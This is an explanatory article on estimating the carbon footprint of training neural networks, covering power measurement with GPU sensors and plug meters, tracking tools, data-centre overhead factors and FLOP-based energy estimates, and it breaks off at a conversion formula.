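# The carbon footprint of training neural networks, and comparing architectures by energy, FLOPs and accuracy

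## How a training run turns electricity into emissions

The carbon footprint of training a neural network is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted as a result of the training. Most of it comes from power stations, because the computers run on electricity, sometimes for months, and most grids get part of their electricity from burning coal or gas. These are operational emissions, as distinct from embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. Operational emissions are calculated by multiplying the electricity the run used by the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of that electricity. Researchers can then compare architectures (the different designs of network) by the electricity and emissions of training as well as by accuracy.

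Researchers were measuring the energy use of image classifiers by 2016, but carbon became a topic in machine learning in 2019, through three papers. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) sampled the power draw of processors while they trained several well-known language models, then converted the electricity into pounds of CO2e. The highest result was 626,155 pounds, for an automated architecture search. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that 75% to 90% of them, depending on the conference, aimed at accuracy. It called for the field to report efficiency as well, preferably as a count of arithmetic operations. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced a web calculator that roughly estimates emissions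 from the type of processor, the number of hours and the region.

### What the computers are doing

A neural network is a long series of matrix multiplications with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights usually start out random, and training sets their values. The program runs a batch of examples through the network to get predictions (the forward pass), then measures the error by comparing them with the right answers. Working backwards from the output to the input, it calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error (the backward pass). It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error (the weight update) and moves on to the next batch. Going through the whole training set once is called an epoch, and a run may need anywhere from one epoch to several hundred.

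Each operation in training is simple, but there are a huge number of them, so the work suits chips that do many calculations at once, usually graphics processing units, or GPUs (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*). A typical training server (a "node") holds eight GPUs, along with memory, storage, network links, fans and ordinary processors (CPUs) that coordinate the work. Large runs spread the work over a cluster of these servers, and the building that houses them uses additional electricity for cooling and power conversion.

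GPUs use the largest share of the electricity. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) cites figures of around 70% of the computer's consumption for GPUs, 15% for CPUs and 10% for memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for only about 40% of the power entering a frontier AI data centre at peak operation, because that total also includes the rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling.

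### Power, energy and operations

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy, which is measured here in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A device that draws one kilowatt uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour and two in two hours. Emissions depend on the total energy used, so a machine that draws more power can still emit less if it finishes enough sooner.

A training run that draws more power can use less energy if it finishes sooner. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier twice on the same eight-GPU server, for 200 epochs each time, and changed only the batch size. With batches of 512 images, the server drew a median of 4.68 kW and took almost 27 hours, using 123 kWh. With batches of 4,096, it drew 6.26 kW but finished in a little over five hours, using 30 kWh. The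 slower run used more energy partly because the server draws 1.86 kW even when idle, and that baseline adds up over a longer run.

Even specialists confuse power with energy, so the units in a reported footprint are worth checking. Strubell and colleagues give their result in kilowatt-hours but call it "total power". Bouza Heguerte and colleagues give an example in which a process uses half of a 2-watt processor for an hour, and calculate 1 kWh; the correct answer is 1 watt-hour, a thousand times less.

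FLOPs are floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, and they measure the amount of work a computation needs. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a processor's speed. If a job needs 10^20 FLOPs and a GPU sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, the job takes a million seconds, or about 278 hours. Papers often use "FLOPS" for either one, and Lacoste and colleagues even write "FLOPS per second", which could be read as operations per second per second. Schwartz and colleagues avoided the term by writing FPO.

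### The basic equation

Nearly every estimate of operational emissions is some version of one multiplication:

emissions = average power × time × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity

With power in kilowatts, time in hours and carbon intensity in kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the answer comes out in kilograms.

Average power is the mean draw of the computing equipment over the whole run, not its peak or rated power. Rated power, often given as thermal design power (TDP), is the manufacturer's design figure for a chip under sustained load. Time is how long the equipment runs. Papers often multiply this by the number of chips and report GPU-hours, so eight GPUs running for 100 hours make 800 GPU-hours.

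The overhead factor is power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), defines it as the total energy a data centre consumes over twelve continuous months, divided by the energy its IT equipment consumes over the same period. A PUE of 1.2 means for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, the site uses another 0.2 on cooling, power conversion, lighting and so on. The survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) found a mean of 1.52, or 1.36 with larger facilities weighted more heavily, while new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower.

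Carbon intensity is the emissions per unit of electricity, and it depends on which power stations supply the grid. The proper unit for emissions is CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent), which expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect.

Eight GPUs that draw an average of 400 watts each use 320 kWh in 100 hours. In a data center with a PUE of 1.2, the total rises to 384 kWh. At the 2024 world average of 0.445 kg of CO2 per kWh, from the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2025* (2025), generating that electricity emits about 171 kg of CO2. The average excludes other greenhouse gases, so the full CO2e figure would be somewhat higher.

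The equation multiplies its factors, so the result changes in proportion to each one. The table changes one factor at a time. Its regional carbon intensities are the 2025 values in the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), which also gives a newer world average of 0.435.

| Change to the example | Electricity, with overhead | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 384 kWh | 171 kg |
| GPUs draw 300 W instead of 400 W | 288 kWh | 128 kg |
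| Run lasts 200 hours instead of 100 | 768 kWh | 342 kg |
| PUE of 1.52 instead of 1.2 | 486 kWh | 216 kg |
| European Union grid (0.170 kg/kWh) | 384 kWh | 65 kg |
| Indian grid (0.695 kg/kWh) | 384 kWh | 267 kg |

Location makes the largest difference here, with emissions for identical work differing by a factor of four between the European and Indian rows. The table treats the equation's factors as independent, but in a real run changing one usually changes another. Switching off four of the eight GPUs halves the power, but if the job then takes twice as long, it uses the same amount of energy. In the batch-size experiment, energy use fell even though power rose.

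The 171 kg is also too low for a real server, because the 3.2 kW covers only the GPUs. Multiplying GPU energy by PUE adds the cooling but still omits the CPUs, storage and network, because PUE's denominator is the energy of all the IT equipment. From manufacturer's specifications, Epoch AI estimates that a whole server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, for a combined factor of 1.74. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses this factor in its accounts of the Olmo 3 language models. Applying it to the example raises the electricity to 668 kWh and the emissions to about 297 kg. The factor is itself rough, because it describes one Nvidia system at full load and the Olmo team used it for an older generation of server.

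The equation has changed little since 2019. For one version of the Transformer, a translation model, Strubell and colleagues multiplied 1,515 watts by 84 hours and a PUE of 1.58 to get 201 kWh. At the American grid average of the time, 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kWh, that came to 192 pounds, or 87 kg. Their power term included CPUs and memory as well as GPUs, making it more complete in that respect than many later versions.

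### Three kinds of evidence for the energy

A researcher can usually find a PUE and a carbon intensity, if only as averages, but the energy used is harder to find. A published energy figure may be measured, calculated from rated power and hours, or estimated from a count of FLOPs, and these methods are not equally reliable.

Measuring a training run's footprint means recording the power draw during training. A wattmeter at the plug captures the whole server, while sensors inside the chips capture only the chips. Most measured footprints are still partly estimated. Strubell and colleagues ran each model for at most a day on their own GPUs, then scaled the power they recorded by the training times and hardware reported in the original papers. Morrison and colleagues sampled their GPUs at sub-second intervals, which is about as good as current practice gets, but estimated everything else in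 the building using the factor of 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2 from the data-centre operator.

When nobody logged the power used in a training run, researchers commonly estimate its energy use by multiplying the chips' rated power by the hours they ran. This method is appealing because it can be applied years later to any paper that reports its chips and GPU-hours. The calculator by Lacoste and colleagues works this way, as did Meta's published estimates for its Llama models. Morrison and colleagues note that Meta's estimates assumed the GPUs drew 100% of their rated power throughout.

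In practice, servers draw less than their rated power. The server that Latif and colleagues tested is rated at 10.2 kW, but it drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a 13-billion-parameter language model with its GPUs 93% busy. It reached only about 8.4 kW in a stress test designed to load the GPUs and CPUs as heavily as possible. Across a wider set of workloads on this type of server, Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%.

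Those machines were mostly busy, and the error can be far larger on an underused one. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues trained a small image-denoising network for two hours on an eight-GPU server whose GPUs were, on average, only 14% in use. The wattmeter read 2.10 kWh. The rated-power calculator gave 4.80 kWh, more than double, even though it counted only the GPUs. Rated power is best treated as an upper limit for the equipment it covers. An estimate that uses it for the GPUs and omits the rest of the server overstates the GPUs' consumption but leaves out everything else, so it may be close to the true total by chance.

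The remaining method estimates energy from the number of FLOPs a model needs. Dividing that number by the speed the hardware sustains gives the training time, and multiplying the time by the power gives the energy. The earlier job of 10^20 FLOPs took 278 hours, which at 400 watts comes to 111 kWh. This method needs no access to the machine and works even before training has started. Its weak points are the sustained speed and the power, which the estimator has to get from another source.

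The method works well when its parameters have good values. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a server's power from the FLOPs it performs, and its average error was about 11%, well under half that of the rated-power estimates. Its accuracy depended on fitting it to wattage readings from servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so a different chip would need its own readings.

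## Measuring the electricity a training run uses

Researchers can measure power with a sensor on the graphics card, counters in the main processor, a meter at the server's plug or the building's meters. Measurements taken farther from the chip cover more equipment, but they make it harder to tell how much of the power went to one training run. Most researchers measure the graphics card's power and estimate the rest.

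### The sensor on the graphics card

Modern Nvidia cards measure their own power. The incoming current passes through a small resistor of known resistance. The card calculates the current from the voltage across the resistor, then multiplies it by the supply voltage to get the power in watts. This figure covers the whole card, including its memory. Programs can read it through NVML, the Nvidia Management Library, or nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on NVML. Both come with the driver and need no administrator rights, which helps explain why so many published measurements rely on them.

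NVML reports power in milliwatts, and on some cards it also provides a counter of total energy used, in millijoules. The counter is easier to use, because a run's energy is just the reading at the end minus the reading at the start. Fischetti (2026) used this counter in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* to test whether training repeatedly on the same batch of data saves energy, and used power readings only where a card had no counter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) also favors the counter, because power readings averaged over a second blur short bursts of work.

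Data-centre cards generally have an energy counter, but Fischetti found it missing from workstation and consumer cards. Nvidia's Blackwell server cards have one even though a query through nvidia-smi indicated that they didn't, so it is worth querying NVML directly. AMD's cards also have energy counters, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), but the power readings on its MI250X are a running average.

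The power readings have a less obvious problem. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched between high and low power at a controlled rate, and checked how well nvidia-smi's readings tracked the changes. For the cards they could physically reach, they also wired a meter between the power supply and the card and recorded its readings 5,000 times a second.

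The power reading on an A100, a common data-centre GPU, updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so 75% of the runtime is not measured. On the older V100, it updates every 20 milliseconds and averages the last 10, so half the runtime is not measured. When Yang and colleagues ran the same short computation four times in a row on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

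Suppose a job alternates between 400 watts and 100 watts, spending 50 milliseconds at each, so that its true average is 250 watts. Because the job repeats every 100 milliseconds, in step with the sensor, the 25-millisecond window can fall in the high half every time and give 400 watts, or in the low half every time and give 100. With a test load of this kind, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%.

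Nvidia's documentation gives the accuracy of the power readings as ±5 watts, but Yang and colleagues also found an error proportional to the power, usually within ±5%. On an H100 drawing 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts. The size and direction of the error varied from card to card with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, probably because the resistors vary. On any single card, however, the readings rose almost perfectly in line with true power. Two architectures measured on the same card can therefore be compared fairly well, but a difference of a few per cent between two cards may come entirely from the sensors.

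Much of the error is avoidable. Yang and colleagues first ran nine programs, three of them neural networks, once each and used the readings uncorrected. The average error against the external meter was 39%. They then repeated each program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds, and ran four such trials with random delays between them. On cards with sampling gaps, they inserted eight short pauses so that the sampling window fell on different parts of the work. They discarded the warm-up readings and shifted the rest to line up with the activity that produced them. The average error fell to 4.9%, about the error of the sensor itself. Removing the rest would require calibrating each individual card against an external meter.

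A training run that lasts hours repeats a similar step thousands of times. Unless the step's length happens to synchronize with the sensor's cycle, the sensor's measurement window eventually covers every part of the step. The gaps between windows should then add little error to the total, but the ±5% error remains however long the run lasts.

### Newer drivers and newer cards

Driver updates have changed what the readings mean but have not closed the sampling gap on the A100, which has the same 25-millisecond window on every driver that Yang and colleagues tested. Since 2023, nvidia-smi has offered separate "instant" and "average" readings. On an H100, the instant reading has the 25-millisecond window, while the default is now a one-second average. The finding that only 25% of an H100's runtime is sampled therefore applies most clearly to the instant reading. The average may have the same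 gaps, since Yang and colleagues describe it as a running mean of the instant values.

The one-second average can also be inaccurate for short jobs. In *PowerSensor3*, van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) built an external sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second and compared it with NVML on an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card. During a two-second computation, the instant reading followed the true power reasonably well, though it missed brief dips. The average lagged so far behind that it was useless for measuring the computation's energy. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings closely matched those from the external sensor.

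Yang and colleagues found that on the GH200, which packages an H100-class GPU with a CPU, the power sensor covers only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity, less than on the older A100. The "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU's power. Their tests did not include Blackwell, the next generation, so the 25% figure may not apply to it.

The accuracy of the measurement also depends on how a program requests the readings. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image classifiers on an H100 while requesting ten readings a second from nvidia-smi. (NAS is neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks.) In 39% of the epochs they received ten readings or fewer, although such epochs lasted almost 12 seconds and should have produced more than a hundred. The correlation between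 the per-epoch energy from nvidia-smi and that from an external meter was only 0.64. It rose to 0.99 in a smaller follow-up, where they called NVML directly.

Over whole training runs, even nvidia-smi's readings had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter-based figures, but they underestimated energy use by a median of 8.3 watt-hours, when the median run used 67. Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because Kocher and colleagues had to isolate the GPU's power by subtracting an estimate of the rest of the server's power from the meter reading.

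### Processors, servers and buildings

Intel CPUs have energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which cover the processor and usually the memory, and update about 1,000 times a second. Early versions estimated the energy from the chip's activity, while later server processors measure it. The main obstacle is access, because Linux normally lets only administrators read the counters, and they are often unavailable on rented virtual machines.

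GPU and RAPL readings together still miss a lot of the power a server draws. On a machine with four H100s, Kocher and colleagues subtracted both readings from the power measured at the plug. The remainder was 783 watts when the machine was idle, or almost 19 kWh a day, and rose to 941 watts when a stress test loaded the CPU and memory. It must include things like fans, drives and losses in the power supplies.

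A meter at the plug captures all of this. Research meters typically take one to ten readings a second, but the meters on two of the machines that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues tested recorded only once a minute. One reading a minute is enough for a two-hour run but too few for a one-minute run. Cost is rarely an obstacle for a single machine. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used a household energy meter of a type that sells for under €10 and pointed a camera at its display to record the readings.

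Many servers also have a management controller that reports the power draw of the whole machine. According to Kocher and colleagues, these controllers usually take a reading only once every five minutes, which is adequate if the load is steady.

A plug meter cannot separate two jobs that share a server, or separate the power a job adds from what the machine draws when idle, which can be most of the total. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues measured 280 watt-hours while an underused eight-GPU server trained an image denoiser for 16 minutes, and 204 watt-hours when the same server sat idle for the same time. Some tools try to count only the electricity the training process adds. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) argue in *Carbontracker* for counting all the electricity the machine uses while a user has it reserved, since the machine would not be there without users. That seems right for a run that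 occupies whole servers, because nobody else can use the idle capacity.

Plug meters also don't measure equipment outside the server, such as network switches, shared storage and cooling. The building's meters do, but they also include every other customer's computers. Estimates of a training footprint therefore usually use facility readings only in the form of PUE, an annual figure that doesn't reflect the extra power needed to cool a particular run during a heatwave.

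### Adding up the readings

An energy counter needs only a subtraction, but power readings have to be added up over time. Each reading is multiplied by the time until the next one:

energy = (power 1 × interval 1) + (power 2 × interval 2) + …

If three power readings from a GPU are 300, 420 and 380 watts, and each represents ten seconds, the energy used is 3,000 + 4,200 + 3,800 = 11,000 joules, since a joule is one watt for one second. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 3.06 watt-hours. For several GPUs, the total is the sum of the energy each one used.

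The intervals between readings should come from recorded timestamps. If a program is set to take ten readings a second and multiplies each one by 0.1 seconds, any lost reading makes the energy total too low. For an 11.8-second epoch with only ten readings, that method would count one second of electricity and omit the rest. Timestamps account for the missing time, but they cannot show how the power varied between readings.

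### What the tracking tools do

Several free tools automate this work. The simplest is the ML CO2 Impact web calculator by Lacoste and colleagues, which uses the GPU's rated power and the hours it ran. It covers one GPU, so a user with eight must multiply the result by eight. It assumes the GPU is fully loaded throughout and leaves out the CPU, memory and PUE.

The other three are Python packages that run alongside the training code. Henderson and colleagues released experiment-impact-tracker in 2020. It reads GPU power and usage through nvidia-smi and CPU and memory energy through RAPL, then tries to assign a share of each to the training process. It cannot run without access to RAPL. Carbontracker uses similar sources but counts the whole machine. If RAPL is unavailable, it reports the GPU alone, so its results from different servers may not cover the same equipment.

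CodeCarbon also reads the GPU through NVML and the CPU through RAPL, but it fills gaps with assumptions. Without RAPL, it looks up the processor's rated power and takes half of it. If it cannot identify the processor, it assumes a rated power of 85 watts. For memory, it assumes 0.375 watts per gigabyte. The table gives the settings that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues found in 2023, and later versions may differ.

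| Tool | GPU | CPU | Memory | Time between readings | Default PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 Impact | Rated power | Omitted | Omitted | No readings | None |
| experiment-impact-tracker | nvidia-smi | RAPL | RAPL | 10 seconds | 1.58 |
| Carbontracker | NVML | RAPL | RAPL | 10 seconds | 1.55 |
| CodeCarbon | NVML | RAPL or rated power | 0.375 W per GB | 15 seconds | Cloud providers only |

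The tracking packages use a little electricity themselves. When Bouza Heguerte and colleagues tested them one at a time, they added between 0% and about 1% to the energy of the run.

Carbontracker can also forecast a run's total, so that a user can stop early if the cost looks too high. By default it monitors the first epoch and multiplies by the number of epochs planned:

predicted energy = energy of monitored epochs × (total epochs ÷ monitored epochs)

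To estimate emissions, Anthony and colleagues' tool also tries to forecast the carbon intensity of the grid over the predicted duration of training. They tested the tool's predictions on four combinations of model and medical-image dataset, using one GPU. The forecasts of duration were off by 0.8% to 4.6%, and those of energy by 4.9% to 19.1%. In one example, the tool predicted 1.160 kWh for 100 epochs, 13% below the measured 1.334 kWh, even though its forecast of the duration was accurate to within about a minute.

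The first epoch often uses less energy than later ones, so monitoring several epochs should help. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues found that energy per epoch stayed constant in their denoiser. The method does not directly suit a model that goes through its data only once, because the first epoch is then the whole run. For such a model, one could similarly extrapolate from a block of training steps after the warm-up.

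### How far off the tools are

The best way to check a tool is to compare its reading with that of a plug meter on the same machine. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues did this while training their denoiser on three machines for one to two hours. The table shows each tool's energy reading as a percentage of the meter's, before any PUE adjustment.

| Machine | Meter | ML CO2 Impact | CodeCarbon | Carbontracker | experiment-impact-tracker |
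|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight GPUs | 2.10 kWh | 229% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Server with three GPUs | 0.83 kWh | 108% | 95% | 90% | 89% |
| Personal computer, one GPU | 0.40 kWh | 113% | 88% | 85% | Could not run |

All the tools that take readings came out low, as expected, since they leave out part of the machine. On the eight-GPU server, Carbontracker and experiment-impact-tracker both reported 2.09 kWh with their default PUEs applied, almost exactly what the meter read, but only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The tools missed over a third of the server's electricity use, then added the overhead of an average data centre, although the meter covered only the server and no cooling.

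Fischer ran a larger comparison in September 2025, with 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation with an RTX 4090 GPU. It tested inference (running models that are already trained), not training. The image models ran for two minutes each and the language models for fifteen. CodeCarbon's figures rose and fell with the meter's readings but were consistently 20% to 30% too low.

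The static estimate, which used the ML CO2 Impact calculator's figure of 300 watts for the GPU, ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. A constant wattage overstates the electricity used by small models, which leave much of the GPU idle, and understates it for large ones. The largest average draw at the plug was 534 watts. Part of the error came from using 300 watts for the RTX 4090, which Nvidia rates at 450 watts, and part came from leaving out the rest of the machine.

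Kocher and colleagues found that CodeCarbon underestimated electricity use by only about 10% during training on their H100 server, so it would be a mistake to apply Fischer's 20% to 30% to training runs as a standard correction. The error was that small partly because two larger errors offset each other. CodeCarbon assumed that the server's 2,000 gigabytes of memory drew 750 watts, when it actually drew 12. This overestimate cancelled most of the roughly 800 watts that the tool left out elsewhere in the server. On a machine with less memory, it would have cancelled less of that omission.

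So the direction of the error is fairly predictable, but its size depends on the machine. Kocher and colleagues suggest measuring the missing part once and adding it back. The whole server's power is

server power = GPU + CPU + memory + everything else

and the first three terms come from the built-in sensors. Subtracting them from a plug or management-controller reading gives the last term, which can then be added to later runs on that server. They did this at idle and under heavy load to get a range. The largest error fell from 10.3% to 8.9%, and to 6.6% when they first estimated the load with a test program. The improvement in the total is modest, but the result no longer depends on two large errors cancelling out.

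### From the GPU to the whole facility

Researchers on a large cluster rarely have a meter at every plug, so they estimate the total from the electricity the GPUs use. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's factor of 1.74, which accounts for the other server and IT equipment, by a PUE of 1.2. The result is 2.088, so 100 kWh at the GPUs becomes about 209 kWh for the facility. Multiplying by PUE alone, as many earlier papers did, would give 120 kWh and miss more than 40% of the total.

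The correct factor depends on where the reading came from. A plug meter already measures the rest of the server, so its reading needs only the 1.14 for other IT equipment and the PUE. Applying the full 2.088 would count the rest of the server twice.

| Location of the reading | Multiply by | Factor with a PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU sensors | 1.53 × 1.14 × PUE | 2.09 |
| Server plug | 1.14 × PUE | 1.37 |
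| All IT equipment | PUE | 1.20 |
| Whole building | 1 | 1.00 |

Figures from CodeCarbon or Carbontracker fall between the first two rows because they include the CPU and memory but not the rest of the server, and no standard factor fits them. It is cleaner to scale the GPU figure alone or to add the missing server power using the calibration method.

The factor of 1.74 is for a server at full load. It is too small when the GPUs are less busy, because the rest of the machine keeps drawing power and makes up a larger share of the total. In Kocher and colleagues' main experiment, one H100 drew at most 305 watts and the other three sat idle at about 75 watts each, for a total of 530 watts. The unaccounted part of the server drew about 800 watts. Even without counting the CPUs, the server therefore drew at least 2.5 times as much power as its GPUs, compared with Epoch AI's ratio of 1.53. Morrison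 and colleagues applied 1.74 throughout, including to a stage of Olmo 3's training in which some GPUs waited about three quarters of the time and drew only 130 to 220 watts, so their figure for those GPUs is probably too low.

Varying PUE within a reasonable range has a moderate effect by comparison. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, assumed 1.25 and then tried 1.10 and 1.40, which changed most of its impact estimates by 8% to 12%. The operator's own figure is still better than a tool's default, especially since defaults vary. Carbontracker alone has used 1.58, 1.67 and 1.55 at different times, all industry averages. Anthony and colleagues noted that Google reported 1.10 for its data centres in 2020.

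### What a careful measurement should record

Fischetti stores every energy figure with the method that produced it, a practice that would improve most energy reports. The software logs whether a number came from the hardware counter or from summed power readings. It records a failed reading as missing, because a zero from a broken sensor would make a training method look far more efficient than it is.

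A record that lets someone else check or correct the result would include:

- the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the driver version, and whether the figure is from the energy counter, the instant reading or the one-second average
- the tracking tool and its version, the interval requested, and how many readings actually arrived
- which components the readings cover, and which ones the tool filled in with assumed values
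- the start and end times, and whether they include evaluation, restarts and idle time
- whether other jobs shared the server, and how much power the server draws when idle
- at least one comparison with a plug meter or management controller under a similar load
- the energy before any scaling, with each multiplier listed separately, and the source and year of the PUE

It is especially important to be clear about which hardware the readings cover, because even a thorough paper can be unclear about this. Fischetti's abstract refers to joules "at the socket", but the counter behind those numbers covers only the GPU. Keeping the unscaled energy also matters, because anyone who later finds a better PUE or a better estimate for the rest of the server can then redo the multiplication, whereas the original energy usually can't be recovered from a single total in kilograms of CO2e.

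The most useful precaution when comparing architectures is to run them all on the same chip. Fischetti ran both sides of every comparison on one chip and never combined energy measurements from different machines. In the test runs, an Nvidia L4 used 1.21 kilojoules per million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), while an older T4 used 2.10. A difference that large between chips would hide most differences between architectures.

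## Estimating energy from the number of operations

A model needs roughly the same number of FLOPs on an Nvidia T4 as on an L4, so counting operations lets researchers compare designs without using the same hardware. They can count the operations from the design before training starts, or from a published description years later. Energy and running time are harder to measure during development because doing so requires profiling software and direct access to the hardware, as Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) point out in *FLOPs vs Real Work*.

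Schwartz and colleagues made the best-known case for reporting FLOPs. They wanted a measure that would stay the same across laboratories, dates and machines, and found that the usual alternatives all vary. Carbon emissions depend on the local grid, so the same work emits a different amount in another country or at another hour. Electricity use doesn't depend on the grid, but it does depend on the hardware. Running time depends on the hardware, the number of processor cores the job gets and what else the machine is doing.

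The number of parameters (the weights and other values that training adjusts) doesn't depend on the machine, but two models with the same number of parameters can require very different numbers of operations. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) reports that, across published models, the correlation between parameters and operations was 0.994 for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but only 0.772 for convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. Larger input images increase the number of operations in a convolutional network but not the number of parameters.

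FLOPs avoid all these faults. Schwartz and colleagues assign a value to one addition and one multiplication and calculate the total for any model from those. They argue that this total reflects the work the machine does, and therefore its energy use, and that it correlates strongly with running time. The measure also extends to a whole research project, because total computation grows with the computation per example, the number of examples and the number of experiments. They acknowledge that the count ignores memory use, which can add to the energy, and that two programs that implement the same model may do different amounts of work.

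A footprint also depends on the hardware and the grid, which FLOPs leave out. Even on a single machine, the number of operations can be an unreliable guide to energy use. Getzner, Charpentier and Günnemann (2023), in *Accuracy Is Not the Only Metric That Matters*, measured the energy a CPU used to run thousands of randomly configured layers. For convolutional layers, the operation count alone explained 99.8% of the variation in energy. When they added up layer-by-layer predictions for four real image classifiers, the predictions explained only 35% of the variation, and most were too high. They suspect that random layers rarely resemble the ones people design, and that parallel processing and memory optimisations also weaken the link between operations and energy.

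### Counting the operations in a layer

In a dense layer, every input feeds every output through its own weight. Each weight costs one multiplication and one addition, a pair known as a multiply-accumulate or MAC, so the layer needs

FLOPs = 2 × inputs × outputs

plus one addition per output if the layer has bias terms. With 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, that is one million FLOPs, or two per weight.

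A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and reuses the same weights at every position. The count is

FLOPs = 2 × kernel height × kernel width × input channels × output channels × output height × output width

A 3 × 3 kernel that turns a colour image of 100 × 100 pixels into one output channel of the same size needs 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 × 100 × 100 = 540,000 FLOPs. It has only 27 weights, so each weight accounts for 20,000 FLOPs. Because convolutional networks reuse each weight across the image, their parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation they need.

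These formulas cover the forward pass. Training takes about three times as many operations, because the backward pass needs two further multiplications of the same size. One calculates how the error changes with the layer's weights, and the other calculates how it changes with the layer's inputs, a result the program passes back to the previous layer. The forward pass takes two FLOPs per weight each time the weight is used, so the backward pass takes four. Updating the weights takes a few operations per weight, once per batch, which is negligible when a batch holds millions of tokens.

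*Resource-aware Deep Learning for Wireless Fingerprinting Localization* (Cerar, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2023) uses the same factor of three. It cites timings of a small image classifier whose backward pass took about twice as long as its forward pass.

### The rule for language models

In a transformer, nearly all the weights belong to matrices that process every token once. At six FLOPs per weight per token, the count for a whole training run is very simple:

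training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Its parameter count excludes the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. People usually use the full parameter count instead, which makes little difference for a large model.

The rule also omits part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the earlier tokens in the text. That work involves no weights and grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, it adds a fraction equal to

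context length ÷ (12 × model width)

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model whose width and context length are both 4,096, this comes to about 8%. A fuller formula counts twice as much attention work, which would make it about 16%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also adds a term for the last step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. All these terms matter most in small models with long contexts.

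The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model greatly overstates its FLOPs, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the parameter count of the ordinary "dense" model that the experts extend. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters but a dense base of 7.41 billion, so using the full count would overstate its FLOPs by a factor of about 200.

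*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the parameters active for each token, then multiplies by 1.5 because experts on different chips must exchange data, which slows the hardware. In one comparison it cites, A100 GPUs sustained 160 trillion operations per second on a dense model but 115 trillion on a mixture of experts. The correction may improve an energy estimate, but the result is no longer a count of operations and shouldn't be compared with one.

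Fine-tuning methods that freeze most of a model's weights usually save no more than about a third of the arithmetic. A frozen weight needs no gradient of its own, but the program usually still has to run the forward pass and send the error back through it, which takes four of the six FLOPs.

### Multiply-accumulates reported as FLOPs

Many papers and software tools count MACs, and some report them as FLOPs, which halves the operation count. Barba Roque and Cruz found that an earlier paper on convolutions included the factor of two in its formula but not in its released code. The code also multiplied the result by an unexplained 0.0375.

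A single total can mix the two conventions. Cerar and colleagues count two FLOPs per MAC in dense layers but only one in convolutions. Their example network has one convolution (the 100 × 100 case above), one pooling layer that shrinks the image, and one dense layer with four outputs, for a total of 0.312 million FLOPs. Counting two per MAC throughout gives about 0.58 million. Comparing architectures by the mixed count would favour convolutional designs for no physical reason.

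A language model's forward pass should need about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a published figure close to one probably counts MACs instead. For image models, it is safest to run the same counting tool on every architecture and check whether it reports FLOPs or MACs.

### From FLOPs to kilowatt-hours

The conversion to energy takes two steps:

GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

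energy = GPU-hours × average power per GPU

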